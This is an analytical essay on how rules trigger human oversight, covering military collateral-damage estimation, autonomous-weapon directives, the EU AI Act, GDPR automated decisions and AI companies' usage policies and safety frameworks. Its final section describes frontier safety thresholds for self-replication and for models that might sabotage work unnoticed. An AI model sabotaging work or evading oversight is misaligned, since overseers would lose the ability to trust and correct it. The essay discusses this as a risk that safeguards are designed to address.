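Collateral damage estimation comes closer to the bystander rule. When American forces plan a strike on a ground target, they estimate what else the weapon could damage and how many civilians it could kill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described the method in a public 2009 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*.

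The method has five levels, and planners stop as soon as they can show that the risk to civilians is low. They first confirm that the target is valid and check for homes, hospitals and other protected places within range of the weapon's effects. They then consider whether a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another angle of attack would avoid damaging these places. If risk to civilians remains at the fifth level, they estimate casualties from the type of building and the number of people likely to be there by day or night. A campaign's rules determine how many expected casualties a commander may accept before a superior has to decide.

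In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved all of them. The rule put a senior person in charge of the strikes most dangerous to civilians. It is harder to know whether it saved anybody, because commanders may have redesigned or abandoned other strikes to stay below the threshold.

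The threshold also applied to each strike separately, much like the casualty limits for rocket launches. Ten strikes that were each expected to kill 20 people would not have needed Rumsfeld's approval, even though the expected total was 200 deaths.

That figure applied to one campaign. The Joint Staff has since revised the 2009 instruction and restricts access to its later guidance, so readers can learn the method from the published version but not the thresholds commanders use today.

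The estimate and the directive can apply to the same attack, but they depend on different facts about it. In this table, the guided bomb hits a target that an officer chose, and the drone searches an area for radars and attacks any it finds.

| | Senior reviews of the weapon | Approval of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided bomb, desert** | Not required | Local commander |
| **Guided bomb, apartment block** | Not required | A more senior commander if expected deaths exceed the threshold |
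| **Radar-hunting drone, desert** | Required | Local commander |
| **Radar-hunting drone, city** | Required, and again if the earlier approval covered only deserts | A more senior commander if expected deaths exceed the threshold |

A collateral estimate counts the people around a target and assumes that the target is genuine. If the strike-target software mistakes a family's house for a command post, the estimate may include the neighbours but treat the family as the enemy. The 2009 method also left out people passing by, such as pedestrians and drivers, unless planners knew about them. The risk of killing civilians by mistake can therefore be high even when the estimate is low.

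A weapon that picks its own place and time to strike also makes k, the number of bystanders exposed by each error in the earlier formula, much harder to estimate. Planners can count the people near a known aimpoint, but a drone that will choose its own target has no aimpoint when the commander approves the mission. They would have to consider every place it might strike, which is manageable for an hour over a small island but close to guesswork for a day over a province. Limits on area and duration would make the estimate feasible again. This difficulty seems a better reason to care about a weapon's autonomy than any general claim that autonomous weapons are more dangerous.

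### Legal review and the Red Cross position

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review applies to any new weapon, whatever its level of autonomy. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews, including the two legal checks in the directive.

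A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether users can direct it at a military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends heavily on testing. If a drone recognises tanks in 98% of trials on open ground, its reviewers still know little about whether it will mistake buses for tanks in a town. If engineers later retrain the software, the review no longer accurately describes the weapon.

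An Article 36 review can't determine whether a particular attack is lawful. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and both change from hour to hour. Somebody has to make the judgement close to the time of the attack, or restrict the weapon so tightly that an earlier judgement remains valid. The treaty also doesn't require states to use an outside reviewer or publish the result, and few states disclose their findings.

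The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed firmer rules. Its definition of an autonomous weapon emphasises what the user doesn't know: after activation, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, so the user does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules with three parts:

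- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force against people;
- limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, the length, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off.

Limits on targets might, for example, restrict a weapon to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Limits on situations might restrict its use to places where no civilians are present. These measures would protect bystanders even if the supervisor reacted too late, because they reduce how many people an error can harm.

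The ICRC could accept a radar-hunting drone in an empty desert but reject it in a city. It would reject a drone that hunted soldiers in both places, whereas the Pentagon's directive would let senior officials approve one.

### Soldiers are not bystanders

Civilian risk alone can't justify the ban on attacking people. If an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers in a desert with no civilians within 100 km, the expected harm to bystanders is close to zero. The bystander rule would then require little oversight, even though the weapon might kill hundreds of people.

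One response is that this result is right, because soldiers take part in the fighting and the law of war generally allows the enemy to attack them, even when they are retreating or asleep. Fletcher's principle of reciprocity partly supports this, since opposing soldiers endanger each other much as two planes in the same sky do. The comparison fits less well if one side sends drones from another continent. Many soldiers are also conscripts, who did not agree to the risk.

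The law also forbids attacking soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A machine might reliably recognise a uniform or a rifle and still miss a surrender, which depends on what the person means to do. A soldier crawling away from a burning vehicle could be looking for cover, help or a better position to shoot from. People make terrible mistakes in these situations too, but they can at least hesitate and look again.

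A regulator could deal with this by counting surrendering and wounded soldiers among the people at risk. They are no longer fighting and often cannot leave, so the reasons for protecting bystanders apply to them. The Pentagon's phrase "risks to non-targets" seems broad enough to include them, along with a country's own troops, but an estimate of civilian casualties would leave out both groups.

A civilian-risk test would also miss escalation. If an autonomous weapon mistakenly sank a neutral country's warship, the attack might kill no civilians but start a war that killed thousands. The moral objection to delegated killing, which doesn't depend on risk, is a separate reason for the ICRC's second ban.

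### The military case against stricter rules

The best military argument against requiring human approval for every shot is that attacks can come too fast. A missile flying at 300 metres a second and first detected 15 km away will arrive in 50 seconds. If 20 come together, a person who has to approve every interception gets 2.5 seconds for each. That person will either approve everything or let some missiles through, and either way the approval does little to protect people. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised defences is a sensible answer, since the operator can stop the system without having to approve each shot.

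Speed is a much weaker reason for exempting planned attacks. A commander who spends a day preparing to bomb a building has time to check who is inside, however quickly the bomb arrives. The directive partly reflects this, because it exempts weapons that select and destroy their own targets only when they are used for defence.

Jamming is a harder problem for supporters of human approval. An operator can't approve a strike by radio if the enemy has blocked the signal, so a strict approval rule would leave remotely controlled drones useless where the fighting is heaviest. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and movement. Operators can also choose the target before the signal fails. Just Security reports that Ukraine did this in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the target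 groups on their screens, and the drones could continue without a radio signal and detonate on impact.

This keeps a person's decision in the attack, but that decision becomes less reliable as time passes. If a drone loses contact five seconds before it hits a parked bomber, little is likely to change. If it flies alone towards a convoy for 20 minutes, there might be a bus among the trucks when it arrives. Limiting the time between target selection and impact would protect bystanders better than only requiring somebody to approve the target.

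The third claim is that autonomous weapons are more precise. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". A weapon that lands closer to where it is aimed can carry a smaller warhead and spare the house next door, but precision doesn't help if the weapon is aimed at the wrong house. Total civilian deaths also depend on how often forces attack. If better guidance halved the civilian deaths per strike and cheap drones tripled the number of strikes, deaths would rise by 50%. The memorandum gives no figures for either effect, so its claim doesn't justify relaxing the rules before civilian harm has been measured.

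Rivals may also ignore whatever limits a country accepts. According to the memorandum, competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The risk that rivals will ignore limits is a serious argument against giving up a defence that works. It is a weaker argument for keeping weapons that often hit the wrong people, because those weapons waste ammunition and endanger a country's own troops.

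### Reports of autonomous attacks

Weapons that can select and attack targets on their own have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and dives into them. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Newer reports concern drones that may recognise vehicles or people.

A UN report in 2021 described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. In October 2023, *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian drones made by Saker were, on a small scale, finding and attacking targets without human help. In February 2025, Russia began using the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous munition. It can reportedly operate where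 radio control is impossible and carry out a whole attack with no operator.

These reports are good evidence that the capability exists and weaker evidence that a machine chose to kill a particular person. Many of the details come from companies that sell drones, or from a government describing its enemy's weapons. Video of a strike can show what the drone hit, but usually not whether someone selected the target beforehand. Investigators would need the drone's records, which are often destroyed with it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, such drones have struck in a few places but have not been widely deployed.

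### New rules in Washington

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest that outsiders can examine.

The paragraph of the memorandum that orders an update mentions advances in AI, the chain of command and the policy of faster adoption, but not civilians, which gives some indication of what the update might emphasise. The wider policy requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system on which troops depend. Only the military would then have the power to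 stop a weapon, a sensitive subject since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons.

The number of weapons needing review may soon grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The target is to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. A review by three senior officials suits a few expensive weapons better than hundreds of drone types whose software changes every month. The Pentagon could respond by approving broad families of drones, but a single approval might then cover drones that pose very different dangers to civilians.

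The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would put much of the directive into law, including the human-judgement standard and the existing reviews. Systems would have to let people supervise them, end an attack and take manual control. They would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

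The records and incident reports may be the most useful part of the bill for bystanders, because they could show how often each type of weapon hits the wrong people. Without such figures, it is hard to test either the claim of greater precision or the fear of machine errors. But the bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check performance, and the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee finished its draft in June, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

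### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted binding rules by 2026.

ABC News reports that delegates at a week-long conference in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively.

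A group of government experts had spent several years on a draft text, and the May 2025 version used both tests. It defined autonomous weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. It would prohibit weapons that forces cannot use lawfully, such as those that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. For the rest, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", supported by limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

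These limits resemble the third part of the ICRC's proposal, but the 2025 draft had no general ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness as the Pentagon's "appropriate", since each government could decide how much control a situation needs. A limit on area or duration is easier to verify. An investigator who recovered a drone's flight record could show that the drone had searched for six hours despite a two-hour limit, even if nobody could agree how much human judgement had gone into the attack.

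## European law: risk tiers and automated decisions

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to autonomous weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The strike-target software is therefore outside the Act, however many civilians it endangers. If a police force bought similar software to pick out suspects, the exclusion would not cover that use. Kowalczewska observes that technologies with both military and police uses blur the line between security rules and civilian ones.

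For civilian software, the Act is close to the broad version of the bystander rule, which covers everyone affected. A provider's duties depend mainly on what people will use the system for, and on the harm this use could do to health, safety or fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment.

### Four tiers

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Social scoring, manipulation that exploits vulnerable people | Nobody may sell the system or use it for this purpose |
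| **High-risk** | Hiring, credit scoring, border control, some medical devices | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security |
| **Transparency** | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI |
| **Minimal** | Spam filters, most spreadsheet assistants | Almost no specific duties |

The AI Act's newest prohibitions, added by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), apply from 2 December 2026. They ban systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company may not sell a system built for this, or one that foreseeably does it and lacks reasonable safeguards, regardless of how autonomously the system works. The people pictured may never have used the software, so the rule on consent protects them much as the consent argument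 would protect a bystander.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

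The insulin pump is high-risk if its algorithm counts as AI, because a pump that sets its own doses needs an outside assessment. The narrow bystander rule would require little oversight of it, but the Act also covers risks to the wearer's health. The driverless taxi falls mainly under EU vehicle-approval law, which will eventually have to include similar requirements.

A spreadsheet assistant for household budgets is normally in the minimal-risk tier. But if its seller advertises it for every kind of work without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its purpose under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A line in the terms of service forbidding them might not be enough to exclude them.

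Unlike SORA and the rocket rules, the Act assigns tiers without a count of people or an estimate of probability. A tool that ranks six applicants for a bakery is in the same tier as one that ranks six million for a recruitment agency. The Annex III list is also exhaustive, so a harmful use that lawmakers didn't foresee stays off the list until the Commission adds it. A list is easier to apply than an estimate, and a provider can't lower its tier with optimistic numbers, but the list is only a rough guide to harm.

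### Autonomy in the definition and the exemptions

Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", a condition that even software that only makes recommendations can meet. The definition also requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, which probably excludes more systems. A pump that follows a fixed formula written by engineers could run for weeks without anyone approving a dose and still not be AI in the legal sense.

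Human involvement does not move a listed use into a lower risk tier. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission reasons that it has "no effect on the classification" because it can't change what a system is for. This avoids the circularity described earlier, in which a check reduces the risk that made it necessary.

Human involvement matters more under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems even though their use is on the list. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four kinds of exempt task:

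- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- improving the result of finished human work, such as polishing a text that someone has already written;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

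A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work. A tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies might qualify for the third exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the Omnibus simplified but kept. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. But under the draft guidelines, a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it is harmless.

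### Two hiring tools

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. One tool scores their CVs against the job description and puts the 50 highest-scoring at the top of a list, and a recruiter can override the order. Another tool converts every CV to the same template and sorts degrees into standard categories.

The ranking tool is high-risk. The European Commission uses almost the same case as an example. It gives little weight to the recruiter's freedom to override the scores, because they are a primary input to the decision. Ranking applicants by suitability is also profiling, which rules out all four exemptions.

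The reformatting tool can count as preparatory as long as it doesn't evaluate what it converts. It would lose the exemption if it started labelling CVs as more or less useful. It would also lose the exemption as part of the ranking system if the components' joint output materially influenced the decision, because the Commission would then assess them together.

The exempt tool is arguably more autonomous, because it changes 2,000 files without anyone's approval, while the ranking tool only makes suggestions. Article 6(3) therefore mostly tests how much a system influences a decision about a person. Influence is closely related to autonomy, since a system that only assists usually has less influence, but it better indicates what could happen to the applicants.

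The law is still imperfect. If the reformatting tool drops the last page of 1% of 2,000 CVs, 20 applicants may lose their chance of an interview, and Article 14 would not require anyone to watch for the error.

The ranking tool also shows how a person can be in charge of a decision and still miss most of the errors. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 CVs never sees the other 1,950. If the software wrongly ranked ten strong candidates among those, even a perfect review of the shortlist would find none of them. Useful oversight would have to include reading a sample of the lower-ranked CVs.

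### How much oversight Article 14 requires

A system's risk tier determines whether it needs human oversight, and under Article 14(3), its autonomy helps determine how much. If the ranking tool sent out rejections by itself, its tier would be the same, but the employer would need another safeguard in place of the recruiter's review. The employer might delay the rejections, check a sample of them and give applicants an easy way to object.

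The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Kowalczewska reports criticism that this approach gives providers considerable freedom over what triggers oversight and offers little guidance on whether the oversight is effective.

Some earlier EU documents were firmer than Article 14. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the oversight requirement through several of them. In 2021 the Commission held that AI in law enforcement, migration and asylum should never decide alone, and that a human should always have the final say. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system but doesn't reserve the final decision for them.

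An expert group advising the Commission had also suggested that intensive testing could make up for limited human supervision, which would suit systems like the pump. Article 14 retains some of this idea by directing oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data.

The article also covers a danger of low autonomy. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, especially when the system only informs or recommends. A recruiter who always follows the software's ranking gives it nearly as much power as if it made the decision.

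### Two people to confirm a match

The most specific check in Article 14 is the two-person rule for remote biometric identification. These systems compare someone's face, walk or other bodily features with a database, usually at a distance and without the person's active involvement. The system may do no more than suggest a name, so it is hard to explain the rule by the system's autonomy. The rule makes more sense as protection for people the system wrongly identifies.

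Suppose a camera system wrongly matches 100 visitors to people on a watchlist. If one reviewer catches 80% of false matches, 20 visitors would still be wrongly identified. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce that number to four if the two made mistakes independently. If the second always agreed with the first, the number would stay at 20, which is why the rule requires them to verify the match separately.

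The rule doesn't cover systems that only verify a claimed identity. An airport gate that checks a traveller's face against their passport photo makes one comparison. If the gate also searches a police database, the European Commission treats it as remote identification. With 10,000 faces in the database and a one-in-100,000 chance of a false match for each, an innocent traveller would have about a 10% chance of matching somebody.

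EU or national law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the second check by treating it as disproportionate. The exception has some justification, because waiting for a second officer could let a dangerous suspect leave. But it covers the uses in which a false match could lead to arrest or removal from the country, where the bystander rule would normally require more checking.

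Two reviewers also can't prevent every harm the Commission attributes to these systems. People who feel watched may avoid a protest or a political meeting, even if every match is correct.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is harder to classify by use because nobody can list all its uses in advance. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk (broadly, the potential for large-scale harm across the EU) if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also use criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

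Those criteria include the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. Annex XIII doesn't rank autonomy against reach, so the Commission must decide how much weight to give each. Whichever counts for more, the developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but nobody has to approve individual outputs.

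### Decisions that are "solely" automated

European data protection law used autonomy as a trigger for oversight well before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

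A decision must meet both conditions. A fully automated film recommendation doesn't qualify because it is too trivial, and a bank employee's refusal of a loan doesn't qualify because it isn't solely automated, however much it hurts the applicant. This requirement leaves a gap similar to the one that exempts the strike-target software from the Pentagon's senior reviews.

An organisation can exploit that gap by having a person approve the software's decisions without properly reviewing them. Applicants can invoke Article 22 if hiring software rejects them by itself. But if a recruiter confirms 500 rejections in an hour, about seven seconds each, the employer can argue that a person made the decisions, and applicants may lose their right to a proper human review afterwards.

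Regulators and courts have tried to prevent this. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered cases in which Uber had shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

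### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that any decision was the bank's.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the law would have left a gap, because SCHUFA could have said it made no decision and the bank could have said it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

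Under the judgment, the score's influence on the decision matters more than the formal order of events, as it does in the Commission's draft guidelines on hiring tools. But the judgment leaves open how strong that influence must be. If a bank follows the score in 97% of cases, its staff may be approving scores without thinking, or they may be checking carefully and finding that the scores are usually right. An applicant has no easy way to tell which. The case also involved a score that one company gave to another, so it is less certain how the judgment applies to an employer's own software.

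A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), made it easier for people to find out how automated systems use their data. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

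In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal kept the word "solely", so companies would still have an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. The separate Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR.

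The two laws treat the hiring tools differently:

| | Ranks applicants, recruiter decides | Ranks and rejects by itself | Only reformats CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act tier** | High-risk | High-risk | Exempt, if the task is preparatory |
| **Article 14 oversight** | Required | Required, probably more | Not required |
| **GDPR Article 22** | Probably applies only if the ranking largely determines the decision | Applies | Does not apply |

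Both laws clearly protect the applicant only in the middle column. For the tool with a recruiter, the AI Act's protection is more dependable because the employer can't avoid it by having someone click "confirm".

### New dates and unfinished guidance

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It became law shortly before the first deadline, with publication in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It left Article 14 and the exemptions in Article 6(3) unchanged.

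The European Parliament and Council said the delay was mainly because technical standards, other guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were all late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* adds that the Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on high-risk systems, while more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause.

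Some systems may be exempt for much longer. A system already on the market when the rules start doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly, and neither do new copies of the same model. In 2032, an employer could still be using a ranking tool from 2027 without Article 14 oversight. Frequent updates will probably end this exemption sooner for most software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

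The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which determines whether many products are high-risk. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The test depends on potential harm, regardless of the component's autonomy.

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, are still to come.

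### Testing whether oversight works

A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act, but little is available on oversight so far. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) mentions two relevant standards in development, one from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and one from the international bodies ISO and IEC. More than a year later, the Omnibus still cited late standards as a reason for delay.

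Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has had training and whether someone has warned them about automation bias. Such an audit would cost little, but an employer could pass it even if its recruiter approved all of the system's rejections without reading them.

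In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while testers recorded how many bad outputs the overseers noticed and corrected. This would measure the catch rate directly. But to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 60 errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, overseers would have to review about 6,000 outputs to see that many.

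Testers could plant errors to save time, but overseers who see mistakes more often than usual may become more alert, which would inflate the measured catch rate. The result may also no longer hold once the software or staff change, and Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests.

Deciding what counts as an error is harder. A tester can swap two applicants' degrees and see whether the recruiter notices, but can't as easily say who should have been ranked 50th and who 51st. The employer also never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. A test might therefore show that recruiters catch obvious mistakes but reveal little about discrimination, which is one of the main reasons for regulating hiring software.

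Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. This seems sensible for a small firm that can't afford a research team, but it would be risky for a tool used to judge millions of people, since a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. For such a tool, the provider could run the experiment once and share the results with its customers, who would then have to show that their own reviewers work under similar conditions. Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

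## AI companies' own rules

The AI Act's high-risk duties won't apply to hiring software until December 2027. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already requires an employer that builds such software on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to have a person review its recommendations. Customers have to follow the policy to keep their access to the model. OpenAI and Google have similar policies.

All three companies also publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, and their agents ask for permission before certain actions. A single company can require oversight for different reasons in each of these areas. Anthropic, for instance, requires review of a hiring recommendation because of its effect on the applicant, but requires extra safeguards around a model if the model can automate AI research.

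### Usage policies

When Anthropic first added requirements for high-risk uses, it explained that some decisions "may have significant consequences for individuals" and need specialised expertise. The current policy lists 11 high-risk areas, including medical and legal advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. Before anyone relies on a recommendation about an individual in these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The customer must also tell the individual that AI helped produce the recommendation.

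The policy requires a reviewer regardless of the software's autonomy, whether the tool only ranks job applicants or rejects them by itself. It doesn't mention samples or how long a review should take, so it is unclear whether a recruiter who reads only the shortlist has met the requirement.

Some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, need no review, but partial approvals do. An autonomy rule would treat approvals and refusals alike, so this exemption makes sense only if the purpose of review is to protect the person affected. Hiring decisions aren't exempt, which is sensible because moving one applicant up the list moves another down.

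Anthropic uses a different test for machines. Its requirements apply only when hardware both acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, for example by driving where people may be present or by adjusting a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose, which protects people even if the supervisor isn't watching.

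An insulin pump that used Claude to set doses would have to meet these requirements, although its wearer bears most of the risk. A sleeping wearer probably couldn't monitor the pump and stop it. If a qualified person reviewed every command first, the requirements, including the one for independent limits, would no longer apply. This is the circularity problem again, because adding a reviewer, even a careless one, could remove a safeguard that works without any reviewer.

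OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The version from a year earlier referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. This makes the rule better suited to agents, because a tenant could lose their home after an agent files an eviction notice, even though the agent may not have decided anything.

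Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains", such as employment, healthcare and housing.

| | Trigger | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, recommendations** | Advice or a decision about an individual in one of 11 areas | Review it before anyone relies on it |
| **Anthropic, machines** | Hardware that acts without approval and could injure someone | Be able to watch it and stop it |
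| **OpenAI** | An automated, high-stakes action in a sensitive area | Review it, with no set time |
| **Google** | An automated decision that materially harms someone's rights | Supervise |

OpenAI's and Google's rules depend on automation as well as harm, so a customer might avoid them by adding a reviewer in name only, as under Article 22 of the GDPR. The word "meaningfully" in Anthropic's rules prohibits this on paper. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires customers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

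At Anthropic and OpenAI, these rules apply even to customers that sell only to other businesses. Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its models, including developers, companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider and the end users of their products. An earlier version, updated in 2025, applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, "and not for business to business interactions". Under that version, a firm that ranked job applicants for an employer's recruiters could have argued that it was exempt, although the applicants would have borne the consequences.

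ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, dates Anthropic's current text to 12 November 2026. That text still exempts business operations, but only if they don't involve advice or decisions about a specific individual. The exemption now depends on who is affected, which is a much better test than who the customer is.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A usage policy can do little about a customer who intends to cause harm. Requiring a person to approve each step a model takes protects nobody if that person wants its help to make a biological weapon. Frontier safety frameworks deal with such cases by requiring stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, whoever is using it.

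The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches the "critical" threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

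The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a general category for model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of topics for further research, which have no capability thresholds. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed in a similar way. The 2023 version tied stricter safeguards partly to early signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that threshold with one for automated AI research. The March 2025 version set two research thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it can dramatically speed up AI progress.

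Version 3, from February 2026, also covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems and that can act with moderate independence. Such a model might sabotage work without anybody noticing. This threshold is more useful than one based on autonomy alone because it also accounts for the systems a model can access.

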